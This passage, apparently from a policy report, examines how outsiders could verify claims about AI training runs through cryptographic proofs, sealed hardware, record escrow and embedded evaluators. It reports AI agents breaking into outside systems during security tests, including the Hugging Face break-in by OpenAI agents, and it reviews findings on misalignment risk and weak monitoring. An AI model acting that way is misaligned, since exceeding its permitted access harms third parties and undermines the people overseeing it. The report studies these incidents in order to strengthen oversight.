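Most proof systems therefore restate the model's calculations in whole numbers modulo a large prime, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. Sums in this arithmetic are exact and come out the same in any order. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that it is slow on AI chips because many systems use numbers about 256 bits long, while the chips' fastest circuits multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits. Until very recently, proof software did not use those circuits.

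The developer also has to account for every intermediate result. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, roughly 200 times the size of the model. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time. Functions such as exponentials are awkward to express with addition and multiplication, so the developer proves that each input and output appear together in a table of correct values.

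Restating the arithmetic also changes what the proof establishes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that the proof covers a whole-number version of the calculation, which differs slightly from what the chips did. That difference is tolerable for a single answer from a finished model, but in training, small differences grow from step to step, so the whole-number version would not produce the weights the developer released.

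### What researchers have measured

| System | What the developer proves | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | One pass through 262,144 examples | Logistic regression with 1,024 inputs | At least 72 seconds |
| zkDL | One training step | 10 million weights | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10 million weights | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds |

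Srivastava and colleagues put the size of a proof for logistic regression, a much simpler method than a neural network, at 350 megabytes. The proof for Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues introduced in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), is only 1.36 megabytes. Each Kaizen proof also covers the earlier steps, so the developer doesn't have to hand over a separate proof for every step. Covering the earlier steps takes extra work, which accounts for part of the gap between Kaizen and *zkDL* (2023). *zkDL* also used a different kind of network and software written for graphics chips.

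VeriLoRA works on much larger models because it only proves fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Even so, Xia and colleagues report that proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as performing it. At 250 seconds per proof, one chip would take about nine years to prove 1.15 million steps. Pretraining adjusts all of the weights, and a thousandfold overhead on the Llama run would cost $60 billion to $120 billion.

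### FlashProve

Proofs about finished models have improved much faster. In November 2026, Anthropic and several academic partners released FlashProve, which lets a company prove that a particular model produced a particular answer. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the team built it because a customer can't otherwise tell whether a routing service has substituted another model or an attacker has altered the answer.

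The company first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that this takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. After answering a request, the company produces a proof that the committed weights generated the answer. The request and answer together can contain at most 1,024 tokens.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the team's tests of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active on each token. One H100 proved about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in about 17 seconds. Proving used about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

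An earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove the processing of 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. FlashProve, running on a newer chip and with a model that has more active weights, is about 40 times as fast per token. The FlashProve team also used the proof language Lean to show that one version of its checking program accepts only valid statements. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that its paper, its Lean version and the code people run describe exactly the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

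FlashProve can't prove training because it doesn't cover calculating or applying changes to the weights. Its efficiency also depends on the weights staying the same, but training changes them at every step. At 39 minutes each, commitments to 1.15 million sets of weights would take about 85 years on the same equipment.

FlashProve could still help with claims about training. Once a checker has traced a training log to a final set of weights, the developer could use FlashProve to show that customers are getting answers from those weights. Governments might also use such proofs to enforce a ban on training, by requiring companies to prove that their chips spent all their time generating answers from approved models. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against relying entirely on checks of inference. Checks on training itself are harder to build,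 but they would let governments permit some training within agreed limits.

### Proving the result instead of the run

A developer can avoid the cost of proving a million steps by proving something about the finished model. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, propose the following procedure:

1. The checker chooses a measure, such as the average loss on a set of passages, and a range of acceptable values.
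2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. The checker reveals the passages.
4. The developer runs the model on them and proves what the loss was.

The order matters because a developer that knew the passages in advance could train the model on them. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on the length of the training run. For a model with 13 billion weights, Liang and colleagues measured 131 seconds of proving time for 512 tokens and less than half a second to check the proof. They timed the main operations separately, so a complete proof would take longer.

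The system would suit a developer that publishes its pretraining loss but keeps the weights secret. It could also give a checker a reliable figure for the loss of OpenAI's model on Tristan Buckmaster's Navier–Stokes drafts, although a low loss would still have innocent explanations. The system's name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training, which is misleading because the proof does not show which data or procedure produced the weights.

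*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) also has the developer prove a statement that does not depend on the number of training steps. The developer proves that the weights are close to the best possible ones for the committed data. This test is sensible for simple models whose training has a single best answer, but nobody can calculate the best possible weights for a large language model.

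### The disagreement over cost

In a 2025 report on verifying international AI agreements, Baker and colleagues estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. For the Llama run, that would be $30 trillion to $60 trillion, or one to two years of US economic output. They also warned that developers would have to reveal their models' designs.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this as a fair description of existing methods, but argue that a different method would add only about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of the Llama run. Their developer records enough during training to make later cheating difficult, and then proves only what an auditor picks at random:

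1. **Before training**, the developer publishes its combined hash of the training procedure, dataset and starting weights. It can add promises, such as a maximum amount of compute.
2. **At the first step**, the auditor picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the committed procedure. This shows that the procedure works on the developer's chips and isn't just a document.
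3. **During training**, the chips add numbers in a fixed order so that the developer can repeat any step exactly. For each layer at each step, the software publishes the roots of Merkle trees over six tables of intermediate results.
4. **On the network**, a device that belongs to the auditor hashes the traffic between machines, which gives the auditor an independent record to compare with the developer's.
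5. **When the auditor issues a challenge**, it chooses a step and some entries in the tables, after the developer can no longer change the hashes. The developer repeats the step on its own chips and proves that the chosen entries are correct and match the published hashes and the network record.
6. **As the proofs accumulate**, they carry a running total of compute and show that it is still below the promised maximum. The software combines them into one proof of about 200 kilobytes.

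The proofs cover the rounded arithmetic the chips actually perform. A computer stores a rounded number's sign, digits and exponent as whole numbers, so the proof software can express the rounding rules as equations, about 90 for each multiplication and addition. For functions of a single 16-bit number, it uses a table of all 65,536 possible inputs.

The auditor picks 4,605 entries at random from each table for the developer to prove, because proving every entry would take far too much work at ninety equations per operation. If at least 1 per cent of a table's entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most about one in 10²⁰.

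Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate these costs for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B:

| What the auditor challenges | Proving time on 1,024 chips | Cost of each | Number in their example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
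| A full step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The total of $326,000 is about 0.3 per cent of the cost of a $100 million run. Most of the overhead comes from making training exactly repeatable.

Each proof still takes far more computation than the training it checks. The estimate for a "full step" assumes 2,048 tokens, while the Llama run's largest batches held 16 million. At the speed of the Llama run, one H100 could train on 2,048 tokens in about 12 seconds. The proof takes about 7,200 chip-hours, roughly two million times as much chip time, even though it checks only a sample of the entries. Both groups therefore consider proving a whole run impractical. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues get a low total by sampling twice, first the steps and then the entries within them.

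Like ordinary replay, this would probably miss a single false step, because the 10,610 challenges in the example would have less than a 1 per cent chance of testing it. The proof hides the developer's data and weights from the auditor, but it doesn't make the false step more likely to be caught.

### Why claims about compute are easier to prove

A developer that falsely claims to be below a legal threshold has to hide a large amount of work, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe how each way of hiding it would leave evidence. If the model had more weights per layer than declared, its weight tables would have the wrong shape, and checking one weight at the start could reveal this. Extra layers would add network traffic and produce gradients that don't match the declared design. Extra training steps would show up in the auditor's count of exchanges between machines.

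Extra data would appear as text that isn't in the committed dataset. If the developer trained on *α* times as much data as it declared, and the auditor checks *Q* random inputs, then:

chance of finding undeclared data = 1 − *α*^(−*Q*)

An auditor would need seven checks to have a 99 per cent chance of catching a developer that used twice the declared data, and 49 checks if the developer used 1.1 times the declared data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000, compared with $7 million to $14 million for 500 to 1,000 full-step challenges.

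If a benchmark of 100,000 tokens were added to 15.6 trillion tokens of training text, the same formula would give an *α* of about 1.0000000064, and the auditor would need around 700 million checks for a 99 per cent chance of detecting the contamination. The method therefore looks much more promising for the EU's compute threshold than for a claim that the training data excluded a particular benchmark.

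### What the proposal has yet to show

Only some of the figures come from experiments:

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1.6–8.2% for repeatable training | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100s |
| 0.5–1.5% for hashing intermediate results | Estimated for improved software; a simpler version added 1.6–3.3% |
| 90 equations per multiplication and addition | Estimated, with a range of 50–150 |
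| One million equations proved per second on each chip | Approximate speed of existing software, possibly optimistic |
| $326,000 for all the challenges | Calculated from the estimated proving costs |
| 36 months to a deployable proof of concept | Forecast, made in June 2026 |

The largest technical risk concerns backpropagation, the part of training that calculates how to adjust each weight. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has proved this step in the chips' own arithmetic for a language model with even a million weights, and that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

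The network device records a stream of bytes, and the auditor has to work out which intermediate results those bytes represent. This is hard because the standard communication software has no fixed public format for them, and its output changes with its settings. The device also can't record traffic between chips inside the same machine, where large models exchange results in every layer.

Silent chip errors could cause false alarms here, as they can in ordinary replay. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of ten million chip-hours. A dishonest developer could also try to pass off deliberate changes as chip errors.

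The protocol covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights on every token. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, reinforcement learning, or runs spread over several data centres, which are large omissions. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues started with dense pretraining because it is the simplest case and the later stages build on it. They expect to extend the protocol to cover the other cases.

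The three-year forecast seems optimistic for all of this, but FlashProve is a reason not to dismiss it. The proposal, published in June 2026, described existing systems as levelling off at about 13 billion weights. Five months later, FlashProve was proving answers from a model with 400 billion.

Paul Wang, one of the authors, writes in a Manifund funding application, *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, that the most likely failure is to find only secure protocols that cost too much, or affordable ones that are open to attack. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* presents a rival design that keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative plan B. Its plan A is to repeat sampled calculations on computers with no outside network connection, so that the checking equipment can examine secret data without leaking it.

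### Trusted execution environments

Sealed hardware avoids the cost of proofs by letting the chip vouch for its own work. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that keeps a program's memory hidden from the machine's owner and can sign a statement of which program it is running. This is called attestation:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate for it.
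2. When the program starts, the protected part of the chip hashes the program and its security settings.
3. The checker sends a random number, which prevents the developer from reusing an old statement.
4. The chip signs the hashes together with the random number.
5. The checker uses the manufacturer's certificate to verify the signature, then compares the program's hash with that of the code the developer claims to have run.

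The signature covers only what the hardware and software put into the statement. A signed statement can correctly show that a chip started a certain training program without identifying the data used. To support a claim about training, the program would have to hash each batch and checkpoint and include those hashes in its signed output. The checker would also need statements from all the chips in the run, since one unprotected machine could supply false results to the others.

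Calculations on sealed hardware run at close to normal speed because the chip does ordinary arithmetic and doesn't have to prove each result. But a checker has to trust that the manufacturer kept its keys safe and that the firmware has no exploitable flaws. Someone also has to read the training program, because the chip will sign the hash of any program, including one written to deceive. A government might reasonably refuse to rely on a foreign company's signature, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that only a handful of companies make suitable chips.

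Nvidia has offered such a mode, called confidential computing, on its main data-centre AI chips since the H100. It works with a protected environment on the machine's central processor, which runs much of the training software. The mode protects customers' data from a cloud company, but according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, it lacks the interface and speed auditors would need to hash all the traffic between chips in one machine, which the researchers' network device misses.

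People with physical access to the hardware have defeated some trusted execution environments, and a developer that owns its data centre has that access. Attestation is therefore more convincing when the chips are in a data centre that the developer doesn't control.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates checks that use existing commercial environments as feasible in the near term, but says more research is needed on resisting a determined government or company. One proposal, FlexHEG, would put a separate processor alongside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure to keep verifiable records of training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that designing, certifying and installing purpose-built chips would take six to ten years.

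In the meantime, existing trusted execution environments could strengthen less demanding methods. Liu and Sharma's system for replaying random steps relies on a disguised signing program that the developer must not be able to copy or alter. If that program ran in a trusted execution environment, the system would rely on the security of the hardware instead of the disguise. Attestation could also support the network records, since some network cards can sign hashes of the traffic they carry. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest using these cards until auditors have their own recording devices.

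### What a perfect proof would leave open

Even if the engineering problems were solved and a developer could prove every step of a run with little extra computation, the proof would not cover other runs. The developer could take starting weights from a model trained in an undeclared run, commit to them, claim they were random, and truthfully prove every step that followed. To rule this out, the developer would also have to prove that it generated the weights from a public random number. Finding undeclared runs on other chips would still require chip inspections or billing records.

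A proof shows which file a run used, but not whether the developer described that file accurately. If a developer describes its dataset as "licensed books" and a tenth of it is pirated, the proof will still pass, because the model was trained on the committed text. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving that a public classifier flags no more than a certain share of the data. That would help with content the classifier recognises, but it could miss a paraphrased benchmark question or text written by another model that had learned the benchmark.

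The proof confirms only that the program followed its code, so faulty software would pass too. One example is the program Amazon's engineers caught swapping rows and columns of weights.

The proven fact may also not matter. Even a perfect proof that a developer used a new data mixture can't show that the mixture improved the model. That requires comparison runs, and someone with permission to read the data would have to check whether it fits its description.

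## Giving a third party the records

A cryptographic proof can show that a model was trained on a particular set of files, but someone still has to inspect the files to see whether "licensed books" describes them fairly. Few developers will make the files public, so the inspector has to be an outsider whom the developer will let in and the public will believe. Drug companies faced the same problem with patient records, which are private and commercially valuable, and they have been giving outsiders access to them for more than a decade.

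### How researchers get patient data

Researchers who want individual patient data usually apply through an intermediary. One of the best known, the YODA Project at Yale University, handles requests for data from trials by Johnson & Johnson and several other companies. The researcher submits an analysis plan and Yale decides whether to approve it, so the company can't turn away someone it expects to be critical. Successful applicants promise not to identify patients, and normally work on a secure server from which they can take results but not patient records.

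Vivli, a non-profit platform that opened in 2018, offers data from thousands of trials by many sponsors. An independent panel judges requests, but some sponsors use their own reviewers instead.

Under a policy that took effect in 2015, the European Medicines Agency publishes the detailed reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a new drug, without waiting for someone to request them. Companies propose redactions and the agency decides which to accept. By its own count, redactions for commercial secrecy affected only about 0.01 per cent of the 1.3 million pages it published in the first year. The agency suspended most publication in 2018, when it was moving from London to Amsterdam, and resumed in 2023. It has never carried out its plan to release individual patient data.

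Navar and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Open Access Platforms for Clinical Trial Data*, found that researchers had requested data from only about 16 per cent of the more than 3,000 trials available on three platforms at the end of 2015. Yet someone who needs the data from a particular trial may not get it. When Siebert and colleagues sought data from 62 trials behind new European drug approvals, they received it for 10, after a median wait of 253 days. An AI developer might replace its leading model in that time.

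### What the records reveal

In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021), John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and journal editor, examined 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020. He judged that 67 of the 153 trials with individual patient data contained false data (44 per cent), compared with 6 of the 373 without it (2 per cent). Someone who invents patients may, for example, copy a block of numbers from one part of a spreadsheet to another, and the published averages will still look normal.

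However, some of the gap reflects which trials the journal chose to examine, because it at first asked for records mainly when a trial looked suspicious and later required them from certain countries. The judgements were also Carlisle's own. Even so, the 73 trials he identified were 14 per cent of all submissions, and he would have missed most of them if he had read only the summaries.

The Surgisphere case shows what can happen when nobody settles access to the records in advance. In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of 96,000 hospital patients with COVID-19 that linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to a higher death rate. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company that said it had collected records from 671 hospitals. The World Health Organization paused its own trial of the drug within days. Other researchers then noticed that the paper reported more COVID-19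 deaths in Australia than the country had recorded.

The three authors from outside Surgisphere commissioned an independent review, but the company refused to give the reviewers the full dataset, citing its agreements with hospitals. The three retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days after publication. On the same day, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper that used Surgisphere data. A duty of confidentiality to hospitals can be reasonable, but the authors should have found out before publication whether it would prevent others from checking their work.

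### What a developer would deposit

In an escrow arrangement, all parties would sign the terms of access before training begins. The AI developer would deposit its records with an outside custodian during the run, and a reviewer could examine them under those terms. The sizes in this table are for a run like Llama 3.1 405B's.

| Record | When the custodian receives it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry, code and settings | Before the first step, then after every change | Small |
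| Hash for every step | Every hour | 37 megabytes in total |
| Training text, in order | As the run uses it | 62 terabytes |
| Full checkpoints, one per 1,000 steps | As the software saves them | 4.7 petabytes |
| Restarts, abandoned branches and test scores | Automatically, as they occur | Small |
| Chip-hours | Monthly, directly from the cloud company | Small |
| Hash of the released model | On the day of release | 32 bytes |

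At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, storage would cost about $1.1 million a year, nearly all of it for checkpoints. That is 1 to 2 per cent of the estimated cost of the Llama run. The custodian could delete nine out of ten checkpoints after a year, but each replay would then cover 10,000 steps and cost $600,000 to $1.2 million.

The hourly hashes matter more than the bulky files, which the developer could send later because the custodian would notice any change.

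### Who holds the key

The custodian must keep the files safe and have no stake in the outcome, which rules out the developer's competitors and any cloud company in the developer's corporate group. It doesn't need to understand AI, because a separate reviewer would do the analysis. That way, the organisation storing the secrets wouldn't also decide what to look for.

The developer would encrypt the files before depositing them, and a method called secret sharing could divide the key among the developer, the custodian and a public body. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives each party one point on it:

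| Holder | Point |
|---|---|
| Developer | (1, 10) |
| Custodian | (2, 13) |
| Public body | (3, 16) |

Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, the key. A line through a single point can cross the axis at any number, so one holder alone learns nothing about the key. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainders after division. The custodian and the public body could together open the files for an inspection even if the developer objected, but neither could open them alone.

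### Showing that nothing is missing

Even a cooperative developer can overlook records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

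Preparing the records for an outsider was enough to expose that gap. A custodian could look for others by comparing the training log with the cloud company's bills and with the released model. If the developer kept the largest files in its own data centre to save money, the custodian could ask for 300 random blocks every month and check their hashes. If 1 per cent of the blocks had disappeared, each check would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss. An undeclared run on chips that don't appear in the cloud company's bills could still escape notice.

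### Which questions a reviewer may ask

The terms should let the reviewer ask any question whose answer would test a published claim. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, for example, a reviewer could search OpenAI's training data for passages Tristan Buckmaster chose from his drafts, and report only the number of matches. Buckmaster would not see the data and would not need to show OpenAI the passages.

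A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, so a thousand answers reveal at most 125 bytes about a dataset with 62 terabytes of text. But a single answer can reveal an important secret, such as whether a developer trained on a competitor's output. Someone could also use the reviewer to search for thousands of copyrighted books in the hope of finding grounds for a lawsuit. Requiring each requester to name the claim they are testing would prevent most such searches. It would still allow a few that developers dislike. For example, if a company has publicly denied using pirated books, someone could ask to test that claim.

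Some questions can't be answered by searching the records alone. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and run classifiers over the training data. It would also like them to be able to train versions of a model without certain data, to find out what caused the behaviour. An escrow can supply records for this work, but not interviews or the chips for new training runs.

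The parties should also agree on what opens the deposit, and how far:

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| The developer releases a model | The reviewer runs a standard set of checks and publishes the results |
| Someone makes a specific allegation with some evidence | The reviewer searches the relevant records within 30 days |
| A check fails | The reviewer may replay more steps and question staff |
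| A court or regulator issues a valid order | The custodian releases the records that the order covers |
| The developer misses a deposit or closes down | The custodian announces it and keeps what it has |

The public would not receive the weights or the training text in any of these cases. The 30-day limit is only an example, but some limit is necessary, given how long Siebert and colleagues waited for trial data.

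### Protecting secrets and paying for the work

An escrow creates another place from which someone could steal a model. It is probably safest for the developer to keep the weights in its own data centre and give the custodian their hashes, although the developer could then destroy the weights. The monthly requests for random blocks would reveal the destruction but could not recover the weights. For important models, a second encrypted copy seems worth the risk of theft.

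*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, suggests other protections. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI could summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly, and sealed hardware could limit what the AI sends out. The auditors would still have to make sure that the summary left out nothing important.

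Money is a smaller obstacle. METR's longest recent review, at Anthropic, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. At an assumed $300,000 per person per year, that labour would cost about $160,000. Even with several hundred thousand dollars of computing, such a review would cost less than 1 per cent of what a $100 million run does, though replaying training steps would add to the cost.

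Who controls a reviewer's pay matters more than the amount. A reviewer that the developer chooses and pays directly may lose its next contract if it causes trouble. Developers could instead pay into a common fund in proportion to their training compute, and the fund could assign reviewers. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

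### What reviewers have been given so far

Outsiders have never had an escrow like this for a leading model, though METR has examined confidential records at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its reviews mostly covered the models' risks and behavior and did not test whether a training run had followed its description, but they show how companies treat outsiders who ask for records.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigation by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, who spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR accepted no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, mostly because the transcripts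 were so long that it had to use AI to analyse them.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and excluded earlier training incidents. It could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

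The investigators had planned to stay for two days. OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about how it had assembled the data, and again after they pointed out that the data was incomplete. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, objected that METR had no access to the model behind 95 per cent of the activity and had used one of the models involved to analyse the transcripts. Another replied that OpenAI had at least let the team return. Both points are fair. An escrow would have let the investigators compare the first set of transcripts with a complete list on the first day.

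METR's October review shows why it can matter who reads the unpublished version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals the company did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

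Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version could not have discovered this by checking its figures against each other. But the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could not tell whether it had omitted other examples. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, but it did not, and it redacted nothing.

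METR had much more access in the next review, but the public saw much less of the evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training compute, benchmarks, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic paid no fee but supplied free tokens. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details were confidential and could help its rivals move faster.

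METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, which Surgisphere's readers didn't, but they still can't judge the evidence. METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

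| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, October | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The Hugging Face break-in | Risk from misaligned models | Speed of AI research |
| Access | Six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts | The internal risk report | Eleven weeks, about fifteen interviews and internal data |
| Company's rights | Set the dates and redact | Veto or redact | Redact |
| Effect on the published review | Limited direct excerpts | No redactions | Most of the key evidence removed |

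A private version can also be less certain than a public one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI was speeding up its research. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that the effect was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate of just under two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but called exceeding two "plausible". The public statement was defensible but omitted this uncertainty.

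### Why access is not enough

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, describes the promise in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) as employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

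*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) states the main objection in its title and asks how to ensure that the results of this access are useful. In METR's November review, for example, METR saw the evidence, but the public got mostly its conclusions. Even an evaluator with an employee's password may be reading a training log that is wrong or incomplete.

Cotra (2026), who was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, thinks in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, and that reviewers should concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Readers would have to trust that reviewers were not lying, but they could judge the reasoning and notice when a reviewer had been too friendly to the company. Apollo Research, by contrast, proposes a design in which reviewers confirm or refute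 specific claims.

For training runs, Apollo's approach seems the better starting point, because a developer can state its compute or the data it excluded precisely enough to test. Cotra's objection is stronger against broad claims about safety. But a reviewer who is allowed to test only the developer's own claims will not learn about problems the developer chose not to mention, so the terms should leave some time for open investigation.

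Brundage and colleagues offer a way to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. They define four AI Assurance Levels:

- **Level 1** corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. They recommend it as the baseline for all frontier developers.
- **Level 2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at the whole organisation. It is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies.
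- **Levels 3 and 4** take progressively less for granted, and at level 4 the auditor can rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues consider neither feasible yet.

A reviewer who accepts the developer's files as genuine can't offer that highest level of confidence, however long the visit. Outside timestamps, replays of random steps and independent chip records would make false records much harder to pass off, and an escrow would bring these methods together. Nobody has combined them on a run of this size, a problem that Brundage and colleagues leave to future research.

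### How independent the reviewers are

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, set out its requirements in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum says that evaluators should have full editorial control, and that AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. If full editorial control means that a company can't remove text, none of the three METR reviews in the table met that condition.

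Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the forum's members are themselves too close to the industry. Many depend on the same network of donors, and people move between evaluators, charities and AI companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he criticises the forum's more detailed standard because its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also points out that the standard can't remove the pressure that comes from wanting to be invited back.

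In a footnote to its report on OpenAI, METR acknowledges feeling some of that pressure. It writes that it knew its conduct might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions.

Close ties don't prove that a reviewer has changed its findings, and METR has published unwelcome ones. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought that they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Still, a system should not depend on reviewers being brave. Brundage and colleagues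 recommend waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. A legal right of access would help even more, because a critical reviewer would not need the company to invite it back.

### The developers' case for limits

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, supports outside assessment "in appropriate contexts". Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives several reasons to limit it. Repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computation. Some methods would reveal trade secrets, and some infrastructure can't be shared securely. The forum also says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that internal teams know their own systems best.

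Security is the hardest objection to answer. If twenty reviewers can each read the details of a new training method, a competitor or a foreign intelligence service has twenty more people to approach. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping review teams small, having them work on site, and answering their questions instead of handing over files, though these measures give reviewers somewhat less freedom. There is also a shortage of reviewers, which will ease only if companies give more of them work.

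Confidentiality is a weaker reason for removing evidence from a published review when the company alone decides what is confidential. Anthropic may have been right that the redacted material would help competitors, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can tell, and a company has a reason to define secrets broadly. By contrast, the European Medicines Agency made the final decision itself and accepted very few commercial redactions. Training methods are probably more sensitive than most trial reports, so an arbitrator for AI would have to accept more redactions. It could still reject those whose main effect was to hide an embarrassing result.

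### What the law can require

Companies can limit voluntary access as they choose. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating serious findings, but developers don't have to follow these recommendations.

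*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 5 September that California's legislature had passed SB 813, which would require a state agency to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. Passage alone does not make the bill law, because the governor can veto it. Certification could help a developer or a court find a competent reviewer, but a certified reviewer with no right to see the training records would be no better placed than METR to verify claims about a training run.

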